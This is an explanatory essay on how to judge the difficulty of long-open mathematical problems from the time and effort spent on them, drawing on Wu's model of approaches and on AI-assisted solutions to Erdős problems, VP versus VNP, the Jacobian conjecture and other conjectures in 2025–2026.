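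Missing records cause similar trouble. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. He warns that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A problem that AI solves after 50 years may have received almost no work. If someone assumes 50 researcher-years of work on a problem that received only one, the exponent-1 formula gives a 9% chance that another five researcher-years will solve it, instead of 83%.

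In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI collected unsolved problems on which to test AI systems and asked the mathematicians who contributed them how many others had seriously attempted each one. The answers range from 2–4 people to 50–100. Contributors also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of success. These guesses range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the contributors warned that they might be "no better than noise". The number of attempts is probably more reliable, but attempts can vary in length from a weekend to a decade.

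When the full collection came out in July 2026, its lowest tier was based on both years and effort. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines it as problems at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on. This excludes problems that are merely old, though two teams could still have spent less than one researcher-year between them.

One problem from the earlier pilot shows how work gets repeated. Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture in 2019 that they couldn't prove then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and that Geby Jaff got one shortly afterwards. Three models then solved the problem at least some of the time in Epoch's own tests. Adding up all these sessions would overstate the effort the conjecture required, since any one successful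 session would have been enough, but counting only the first success would leave out the failed sessions before it.

Researchers can at least measure effort exactly when the solver is an AI system. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 for each of 68 open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Epoch AI (2026) publishes transcripts of such attempts and lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone since August 2026. The amount of work behind solutions from outside the benchmark is usually unknown. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that the most impressive results have come from AI companies, which have disclosed little about their experiments. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a success came on the first try or after a thousand expensive failures.

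Even Epoch's own records have gaps. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026), the website has not displayed failed AI attempts since June 2026. *FrontierMath* also describes a problem about polynomials with a particular symmetry group, which people solved with help from AI. One of them said that it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. An effort clock for that problem would have to convert the AI's work into researcher-years, which nobody knows how to do for the agent sessions on P versus NP either.

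AI also makes the pace of work less steady. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), says that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. A problem might then receive more work in a week than in the previous decade, while the time it has stayed unsolved barely changes. Any forecast that assumes smooth growth in effort will be badly wrong for that week.

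### Papers, prizes and population

Without direct records of effort, people use proxies. Davidson found sources implying that the number of AI researchers had grown by anywhere from 3% to 21% a year. He preferred to use the number of peer-reviewed papers, which had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades. For a 50-year-old problem with his central first-trial probability, assuming 3% growth gives a 2.1% chance of a solution within ten years, while assuming 21% growth gives 7.9%.

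Counts of papers miss many failed attempts, which often produce nothing to publish. A problem with many papers may have had more partial successes than a problem with few, rather than more work. The count also rises when researchers start dividing the same work into smaller papers. Prizes are a worse measure of effort. The million dollars offered for P versus NP since 2000 reflects how much the sponsors value an answer, and would be the same if nobody had tried to find one. A prize can still help to date a change in effort if it persuades people to start working on the problem.

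For the distant past, Davidson used cruder proxies for effort. He considered the objection that people have wanted to automate their work since about 5000 BC, which would add almost 7,000 failed years to the record. Weighting each year by world population reduces these to the equivalent of 168 modern years, weighting by economic growth to 220, and weighting by technological progress in France to 139. These estimates are much closer to each other than to 7,000, so even a poor measure of effort can be much better than counting calendar years when a record goes back that far.

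Even an exact count of the hours people spent on a problem would not show how they used them. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models an inventor who doesn't know whether an approach is valid or how hard the problem is, so a lack of success could mean either that the approach is invalid or that the problem is hard.

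## When does failure show that a problem is hard, and when only that the approaches were wrong?

In Nicholas Wu's model, from *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, a solver starts with no approaches and pays a cost to think of each new one. Every approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds. Work on a valid one succeeds at a constant rate, which is higher if the problem is easy. (Cotton-Barratt's threshold model adds all work into one total, so it can't separate a bad approach from a hard problem.)

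If ν is the share of approaches that are valid and λ is the success rate on a valid one, the chance that K units of effort on one approach bring no success is

$$S(K)=1-\nu+\nu e^{-\lambda K}$$

The 1−ν is for flawed approaches, which always fail, and the rest is for valid ones that have not paid off yet. Putting in the rate for easy problems gives S_E, and putting in the lower rate for hard problems gives S_H. If δ is the prior probability that the problem is hard, and K units of effort on each of N approaches have all failed, then

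$$P(\text{hard}\mid\text{no success})=\frac{\delta\,S_H(K)^N}{\delta\,S_H(K)^N+(1-\delta)\,S_E(K)^N}$$

Bayes' rule applies here as it did in the example of 500 easy and 500 hard problems, but the survival functions now depend on how people divided their work.

### Five units on one approach, or one unit on each of five

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and half of all approaches to it are valid. Suppose also that the success rate on a valid approach is 2 per unit of effort if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. A valid approach then takes half a unit of effort on average for an easy problem and one unit for a hard one. The figures below show what a solver should believe after five units of effort without success.

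| How the solver spent five units | Probability that the problem is hard | Probability that any one of the approaches tried is valid |
|---|---|---|
| All on one approach | 50.2% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 on each of two | 53.6% | 4.4% |
| 1 on each of five | 71.7% | 23% |
| 0.5 on each of ten | 83.3% | 36% |

Five unsuccessful units on a single approach leave the probability that the problem is hard almost unchanged. A valid approach would have had more than a 99% chance of succeeding by then, even on a hard problem, so this approach is almost certainly flawed. A flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so its failure gives no information about difficulty.

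One unit of work is a much better test of difficulty. After that much work, a valid approach has a 37% chance of having failed if the problem is hard, but only 14% if it is easy. Allowing for flawed approaches, each failure multiplies the odds that the problem is hard by 1.2, so five failures multiply them by about 2.5.

More work on the same approach can make a problem look easier. With one approach, the probability that the problem is hard peaks at 55% after about 0.9 units of work, then falls back towards 50%. Someone who hears that a team spent thirty years on a problem should therefore ask how many different approaches the team tried.

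Wu contrasts the model with earlier economics research, going back to Bolton and Harris in 1999 and Keller, Rady and Cripps in 2005, in which people choose between a safe option and a given risky one. Keller, Rady and Cripps assume that a good risky option pays off at random moments and a bad one never does, so the estimated probability that the option is good keeps falling as long as nothing happens. If that probability starts at 50% and a good option pays off on average once per unit of time, it falls to 27% after one unit without a payoff and to 0.7% after five. In Wu's model, the solver's confidence in one approach can rise during a run of failures, provided that the failures are on other approaches.

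### Going back to an abandoned approach

In the example, one unit of work without success lowers the chance that the first approach is valid from 50% to 20%. If the solver then spends one unit on each of four more approaches and they also fail, that chance rises to 23%. The later failures make it more likely that the problem is hard, so the first approach may have just needed more time.

A rise of three points is small, but in the meantime the expected success rate of new approaches falls from 0.73 to 0.64 per unit, while the rate on the old approach stays at about 0.26. The new approach still has the higher rate, but thinking of it takes effort, and if it takes enough, returning to the old approach is the better choice.

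A solver who knows the difficulty puts a fixed amount of effort into each approach, then drops it and never returns. A solver who doesn't know the difficulty alternates between trying new approaches and returning to ones that have already failed. In one of Wu's examples, where three quarters of approaches are valid, the best plan is to work on the first approach until time 1.06 and on a second until 2.12. The solver then divides effort between the two until 2.25 before starting a third. The amount of work each approach gets before the solver looks for another keeps rising.

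If hard problems just take longer to solve, the solver never stops looking for new approaches. After working on the existing approaches for long enough without success, the solver concludes that they are probably all flawed. The solver's belief about the problem's difficulty then moves back towards the prior, at which the solver was willing to start.

Wu also studies an investor who pays for an entrepreneur's work. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of thinking of new approaches but receives only part of the reward, so they try fewer approaches and stay too long with each. If researchers have similar incentives, for instance because learning a new method takes years and they must share the credit, their failures will be weaker evidence of difficulty than the hours they worked suggest.

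### Counting approaches

The 72% figure holds only if the five approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all five depend on the same assumption, so they are either all valid or all flawed. Then five units spread across them are equivalent to five units on a single approach, and the probability of "hard" falls back to 50%. A field with hundreds of papers may have tested only two or three independent approaches.

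Approaches also share a flaw when everyone is trying to prove something false. For example, most mathematicians believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture until an AI system disproved it in 2026. *P=NP and Bitcoin* (2024) repeats the logician Anil Nerode's advice to try both to prove and to disprove every conjecture. Nerode said that famous mathematicians had already developed all the methods they needed, but failed because the answer was the opposite of what they expected.

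The share of valid approaches matters too. If only a tenth are valid instead of half, failure after one unit on each of five approaches raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to just 53%, because flawed approaches now explain most of the failures.

The result also depends on what "hard" means. In the basic model, a hard problem has as many valid approaches as an easy one, but they take longer to succeed. Many research problems are more naturally described as hard because valid approaches are rare. Wu's general version allows for this by letting difficulty change the whole distribution of success rates. Suppose that half of all approaches are valid if the problem is easy, but only a tenth if it is hard. Each approach that people have tried for long enough to show that it is almost certainly flawed then multiplies the odds that the problem is hard by 1.8. One such approach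 raises the probability from 50% to 64%, and five raise it to 95%.

Suppose that a hard problem is an impossible one, and that half of all approaches to a solvable problem would work. Each exhausted approach then doubles the odds that the problem is impossible, so five would raise a 1% prior to 24%. In this case the solver does eventually stop looking for new approaches. Long failure on one approach is therefore uninformative only about how slow the problem is to solve. It can still be evidence about how rare good ideas are, or whether any exist, but even then the evidence comes from the number of independent ideas people have exhausted.

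### A short proof after 27 years

In Wu's model, work either succeeds completely or produces nothing. Real researchers also get partial results, but these can badly mislead them about how far they are from a solution, as the sensitivity conjecture shows.

Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy posed the conjecture in 1992. It concerns functions that take n bits and return one bit. The sensitivity of such a function is the largest number of bits, at any one input, that would each change the output if flipped alone. Block sensitivity is defined the same way, but for non-overlapping groups of bits, with all the bits in a group flipped together. They conjectured that block sensitivity never exceeds some fixed power of sensitivity.

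Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial had turned the question into one about cubes. On an ordinary cube, one can choose four of the eight corners so that no two are neighbours, but any fifth corner has three chosen neighbours. They asked how many chosen neighbours at least one chosen corner must have when more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube are chosen. A lower bound that grew as a power of n would settle the conjecture. In 1988 Fan Chung, Zoltán Füredi, Ronald Graham and Paul Seymour had proved a lower bound of about half the base-2 logarithm of n, and had found examples in which no chosen corner had more than about √n chosen neighbours. For a million dimensions, the answer was between about 10 and 1,000.

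The gap stayed that wide for three decades. Then, in 2019, Hao Huang of Emory University proved that √n is right. Huang's proof uses a matrix with one row and one column for each corner, built up one dimension at a time:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_n=\begin{pmatrix}A_{n-1}&I\\I&-A_{n-1}\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for two corners is 1 or −1 if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives n times the identity matrix, so its eigenvalues are √n and −√n. The diagonal entries add up to zero, so each eigenvalue accounts for half of the 2ⁿ dimensions.

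The rest takes a few lines, in a version that other mathematicians shortened after Huang. The vectors v with A_n v = √n v fill a space of 2ⁿ⁻¹ dimensions. The vectors that are zero outside the chosen corners fill a space of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹+1 dimensions. Together that is more than 2ⁿ, so some nonzero v belongs to both spaces. At the corner x where v is largest in absolute value,

$$\sqrt n\,|v_x|\;\le\sum_{\text{chosen neighbours } y}|v_y|\;\le\;(\text{number of chosen neighbours of } x)\times|v_x|$$

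Dividing by |v_x| shows that x has at least √n chosen neighbours.

The best lower bound barely improved between 1988 and 2018, so someone who judged progress by it might have concluded that the problem was far from solved. The important partial result translated the problem into a question about cubes, which didn't improve any bound but left a question that one good idea could settle. Partial results are better evidence that a solution is close when they remove a necessary step than when they improve a number.

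The proof is short, but the conjecture still took a lot of effort to prove, because the failed attempts count too. In terms of Wu's model, the short proof suggests that valid approaches were rare but quick to succeed. Huang, who had been returning to the problem since 2012, found the right one in a part of linear algebra that had been standard for generations. Before 2019, nobody could have told whether the problem was like this or needed a thousand-page proof. It is hard to say how often old problems turn out this way, because people remember and retell short, late proofs more than long ones.

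### Proofs that a method cannot work

For P versus NP, researchers have theorems showing that certain kinds of argument can't settle the question, which are better evidence than a list of failed attempts. One of these theorems uses oracles, imaginary devices that answer some fixed type of question in a single step. Gasarch explains that some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them different. So an argument that would still work whichever oracle every computer had, which complexity theorists call a relativizing argument, can't be a proof either way.

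The natural proofs barrier concerns another common plan, finding a property that separates hard-to-compute functions from easy ones. *It's Hard* (2023), a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes an explanation from Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* that telling hard functions from easy ones is much like telling true randomness from the imitation randomness that encryption relies on. An imitation is easy to compute but looks like a random function, and nearly all random functions are hard. A quick test for hardness would therefore expose the imitation and break the encryption. Anyone who believes such encryption is secure has to give up on proofs that supply such a test.

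A barrier, meaning a proof that certain approaches cannot work, can make past failures weaker evidence that a problem is hard, although it is usually taken as a sign of difficulty. Suppose five approaches have failed after one unit each, so that the probability of "hard" is 72%, and somebody then proves that none of the five could have worked. In the basic model, the probability returns to 50%, because the theorem fully explains the failures. If "hard" instead means that valid approaches are rare, the theorem makes "hard" more likely, since five approaches that might have been valid are now known to be flawed. In both cases fewer approaches remain, which can lengthen the expected wait for a solution.

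Failure alone can't show that known techniques are insufficient to solve a problem. Gasarch considers whether ten years without a solution from AI would show this, and answers "probably not". AI systems won't have made every connection between the parts of mathematics by then, and AI companies might lose interest and stop trying.

A barrier also covers only the arguments that fit its definition, so a slightly changed version of an old method can fall outside it. This happened in November 2026 with an algebraic relative of P versus NP. That problem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table is quick to compute, but nobody knows a quick method for the permanent. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured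 that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can produce the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP.

Valiant thought the algebraic version of P versus NP might be more approachable. According to Amir Shpilka in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove That Certain Problems Are Truly Hard*, the permanent is even harder than the problems in NP, so its hardness should be easier to prove. Researchers made much more progress on the algebraic version than on P versus NP, though most of that progress stayed within algebraic complexity.

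On 23 November Anthropic released a proof found by AI, and OpenAI released another later the same day. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that an n-by-n permanent needs a number of operations of at least

$$2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant c. Any fixed power of n can be written as 2 to a multiple of log n, so this eventually exceeds all of them. It is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method.

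Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes both proofs as a highly nontrivial compression followed by diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs something that differs from every item on a list, and Aaronson thinks it lets the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier. He couldn't yet explain how they get around an algebraic counterpart of the oracle barrier. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed for this question.

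The experts' list of promising approaches to VP versus VNP was therefore a poor guide to what would work. A forecaster who counted the failures on that list would have learned little about how hard the problem is.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on the same record

Two complexity theorists disagree about how close P versus NP is to being resolved. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". On 3 December, Fortnow repeated on Computational Complexity that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

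They agree about the answer. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ has hardly moved. It fell from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about how slow such problems must be, and he put it at 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. But his view of how far away a proof is did change. As late as 24 November he was saying that it might come the next day or in a year, and that nobody knew.

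That evening OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication. The usual method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n³ steps, and since the late 1960s researchers had been looking for the smallest exponent that could replace the 3. The proof showed that this exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson was less surprised by the value than that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Another proof the same evening settled how many operations a Fourier transform needs, again with a lower bound that matches the best method.

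Aaronson infers a problem's difficulty from neighbouring problems. If he thought two problems were about equally hard, and one has just been solved, he should lower his estimate of the other's difficulty. This is sound, but it depends on his earlier judgment that the two were comparable. The matrix problem may instead have been easier than he thought, while P versus NP is as hard as ever.

Fortnow bases his argument on the problem itself. A proof that P ≠ NP has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he points out on Computational Complexity that nobody really understands why neural networks can do what they do. He was aware of the new evidence, since he had called VP ≠ VNP the year's most important result in his field. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he had given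 up predicting what AI would prove next, but still thought P versus NP needed new techniques that AI wouldn't find on its own.

The commenter Patrick answered with the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved using techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it. A few centuries ago, someone could have said that nobody would ever prove it, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. But having to rule out infinitely many possibilities is normal for a mathematical theorem, and is weak evidence of how long the proof will take to find.

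Fortnow's better argument is that there are no good approaches. He may well be right, but VP versus VNP weakens his inference from this to "not in my lifetime", because the approach that worked there wasn't the one designed for the purpose. It does so only somewhat, since researchers chose the algebraic version in the hope that it would be easier.

The two theorists could agree on how strong the November evidence is and still disagree about how close a proof is. Suppose those results were four times as likely if a proof of P ≠ NP is less than ten years away as they would be otherwise. Someone who had given such a proof a 10% chance should now give it 31%, while someone who had given it 1% should now give it 4%. Neither theorist has published a figure of this kind, so we cannot tell how much of their disagreement is about the new proofs and how much comes from their earlier estimates.

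## What did the AI solutions of 2025 and 2026 show about long-open problems?

In late 2025, AI systems began to work through old mathematical problems in bulk, which gave a rough test of whether a problem's age is a good measure of its difficulty. If it is, the systems should have done much worse on old problems than on young ones. If age mostly reflects a lack of attention, a cheap solver that tries every problem should have found many old ones easy. The results vary greatly with which old problems one examines.

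### Old problems that few people had tried

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team spent a week running an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open in the public database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures along with the successes. The agent checked its own work and proposed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a misread or badly stated version of the question. The remaining 13 settled their problems, nine with solutions that already existed in the literature and four with new ones.

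The team said these problems had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". Its experts thought that none of the four new solutions amounted to a research paper, and that some were at the level of student exercises. A 1981 paper had answered Problem 1089 in passing, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

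Nine of the 13 problems, then, were still counted as open after somebody had solved them. In this database, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. The number of solutions thought to be new was once nine, and it fell to four as people found earlier work. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that somebody had already found the remaining four too.

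We can infer little from this about the other 687 problems. In the earlier example of 500 easy and 500 hard problems, about 5% of those still open after thirty years were easy and had lasted by luck. At that rate, a list of 700 would include about 35 easy problems. A solver that tries the whole list will solve those first, so 13 easy successes are unsurprising even if age is a good guide to the difficulty of most problems on the list.

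In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team tried an AI agent on 353 open statements from the Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, this cost a few hundred dollars per problem. The team used statements that people had already translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so nobody had selected them for importance. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to seven problems. The agent clearly resolved four of these. The answer to a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two remain open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

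Thomas Bloom, who runs the database, had earlier criticised people for using it to measure AI progress, partly because the effort already spent on its problems varied so much. He says many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website popularised them. Their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. When he started the site in 2023, he hoped modern methods would solve such problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

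Some problems came off the open list just because people paid attention to them. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI systems were solving many problems, 111 entries went from open to solved, though some of those solutions were also years old. By August 2026 the database had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

Some problems fall between neglected and famous. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, but neither he nor anyone else could prove for 42 years that the method always settles there. Ernest Ryu of UCLA had tried a few times. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how he tried again in October 2025 with ChatGPT, checking its answers and feeding the correct parts back to it. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Ryu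 said he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. With a group that small, people may have done very little work on the problem in those 42 years.

### Old problems that many people had tried

For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom picked the 68 open conjectures that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. Mathematicians had given most of them a lot of attention in recent decades. Within the benchmark's $300 limit, GPT-6 Astra solved only two, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra reached five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

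One of the five is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. The problem, which dates from 1931, is to determine how tightly one can pack a set of whole numbers if all its subsets must have different sums. If a problem's age closely matched its difficulty, this one should have been among the last to be solved.

Another is a conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962. It concerns graphs, which are networks of n points joined by lines, and trees, which are connected networks without loops. They conjectured that a graph with more than (k−2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, but Astra's proof of the whole conjecture is short. It considers all the orders in which one could list the n points, and in each order counts the neighbours of the point that comes first. Each point comes first in (n−1)! of the orders, so if the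 graph has m lines, the total count is 2m(n−1)!. An inductive argument shows that a graph without the tree has a total of at most (k−2)n!. Therefore

$$2m\,(n-1)!\le (k-2)\,n!\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

and any graph with more lines than this must contain the tree.

As with the sensitivity conjecture, the successful argument was quick to carry out but hard to think of. Neglect doesn't explain why people missed it for 64 years. Bloom also describes the solutions to two more of the five problems as elementary. He considers the fifth proof the most difficult and expects it to take time to understand properly.

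Astra's successes were concentrated on a few conjectures. It solved one in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on 56 others all failed. Across the conjectures it solved or tried at least twice, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, the successes would have been spread thinly over many conjectures. Bloom had chosen all 68 conjectures as hard for people, but their difficulty for Astra evidently varied greatly.

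Astra's failures also didn't show much about what the next system could solve. By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 conjectures as solved, 12 more than Astra's five, and many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release. Only seven of the conjectures Astra left unsolved had received fewer than two full attempts, so at least five of the 12 had remained unsolved after two or more full attempts a couple of months earlier.

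### Success rates that measure different things

OpenAI's release came on 6 October 2026 and contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 were fully solved. It is tempting to line this up with the earlier efforts:

| Problems attempted | Date | Successes | Success rate |
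|---|---|---|---|
| 700 Erdős problems marked open | December 2025 | 13 settled, 4 by new solutions | 1.9%, or 0.6% for new solutions |
| 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | May 2026 | 9 statements | 2.5% |
| 68 conjectures chosen for difficulty and interest | August 2026 | 2 conjectures | 2.9% |
| About 4,000 problems across mathematics | October 2026 | 372 results, about 234 of them full solutions | 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions |

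Differences in systems and budgets could explain why Bloom's hardest problems look easier than the ordinary ones in the table. The systems changed between rows, and in 2026 a few months made a large difference. On FrontierMath Erdős, each system got one attempt per conjecture, and the budget limit applied to failed attempts too. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which excludes the computing used on failed attempts.

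The tests for success also differed. Feng and colleagues had experts read the solutions, whereas the 68 conjectures required a complete proof in Lean. Writing a Lean proof can be far more work than finding the argument. The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

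Even one company's figures can differ widely. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a 45% rate that OpenAI had announced earlier. A change in the list of problems can easily produce a gap like that, so the gap doesn't show that the systems got worse.

To test how a problem's age relates to its difficulty for AI, researchers would need to run one system, with the same budget, on problems of different ages that had received similar amounts of earlier work. Nobody has published such a comparison. A simpler experiment would run the benchmark's procedure on a random sample of the nearly 600 open Erdős problems that Bloom did not choose. If the system did no better on those than on his 68, his judgment of what is hard for people would be a poor guide to what is hard for AI.

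### Four famous problems

Neglect can't explain why the best-known problems stayed open so long. These were the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis, all of which were resolved between May and November 2026.

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The AI counterexample used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. People missed it partly because most of them believed the conjecture, but some had tried to refute it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed. He described the successful construction as "intimidating". To find it, a person would have needed to doubt the conjecture,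 know algebraic number theory and persist through a forbidding calculation, and few people were likely to do all three.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Keller's conjecture implies that if a map stretches volume by the same nonzero amount everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5.

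A counterexample of this kind is easy to check. One multiplies out the determinant to see that it is constant, then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place and so has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. People seem to have lacked a good way of guessing where to look. The problem stayed open for 87 years even though the answer was not long and checking it required no new theory.

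Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis more recently, in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c greater than 1, every method needs at least cⁿ steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes it, with a running time that eventually falls below cⁿ for every such c. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm without human input.

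Many researchers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems must be hard, but that work doesn't test the hypothesis itself, so a count of papers that mention it would overstate how hard people had tried to refute it. Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that the idea was within reach of people who thought to look for it.

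The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and of the four problems, it is the one whose long time unsolved is hardest to explain by a lack of attention. It is the conjecture that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers at the edges of the strip, which became narrower farther along it. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero lies in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. The number theorist Frank Calegari commented that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

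According to Leech and colleagues, the proof introduces a new sieve (a method for counting primes by filtering out other numbers), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. It also took much more computing than the release's typical result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and internal Claude models settled the full hypothesis on 20 November. The earlier result suggests that people had been missing, at least in part, a way to combine methods they already had. It doesn't show that the rest of the hypothesis was settled in the same way.

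Roman Sauer described a similar experience with two less famous problems in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release. He considered the two problems as far apart as possible, but OpenAI's solutions to both used his favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Mathematicians tend to reuse a few tricks on the problems they know, so a published trick can go untried for years on a problem it would solve.

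Problems that need a new theory are more likely to be among those AI didn't solve, so the solutions don't show that most old problems only need somebody to combine existing ideas. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying in August that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". The pattern in the solutions may reflect the strengths of the 2026 systems as much as the reasons problems stay open.

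### When one tool changes many hazard rates

Before AI, it was reasonable to treat conjectures as roughly independent, because a proof in group theory was little evidence of when somebody would settle a question about graphs. An AI system that works on both kinds of problem raises the chances of solving both at once, and such systems spread quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

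Suppose that in August 2026 two forecasters each gave all 68 benchmark conjectures a 5% chance apiece of being solved by the end of October. The first treated the outcomes as independent. The second thought there was a 10% chance that a much stronger system would appear, and that each conjecture had a 32% chance of being solved if it did and a 2% chance if it didn't. Both expected 3.4 solutions.

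| | Independent conjectures | Shared dependence on a new system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for any one conjecture | 5% | 5% |
| Expected number of solutions | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance of 17 or more solutions | about 1 in 34 million | 9% |
| Chance for a second conjecture, once one has fallen | 5% | 21% |

The actual number was 17. The table shows how badly a forecast can go wrong if it gets each problem's chance right but leaves out what the problems have in common. Its inputs are invented, so it doesn't show that the other forecaster had the right model. Sempere's simulated totals for Wikipedia's conjectures also assume that the problems are independent.

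In the last row, news about one problem changes the forecast for another because it is evidence that a capable new system exists. A solution can also suggest techniques for solving other problems. After the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, another old Erdős problem, about how sets grow when one adds or multiplies their members.

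The rates didn't all rise, however. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at lists of problems fixed in advance. Mathematicians had settled 13 entries on Ben Green's list of 100 problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026 they settled two more and half of another, with AI contributing to one of the two and to the half. Even if the half is counted as a whole, the chance of settling three or more in that time at the old rate would have been about 11%, so this is only weak evidence of a change. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, showed no speed-up, and none of its 17 solutions involved AI.

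In the same month, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that about 99% of current questions would be answered by the end of 2026. In October, more than half of the Erdős problems were still open. A shared tool can sharply raise the hazard rates of many problems while having little effect on a large group of others.

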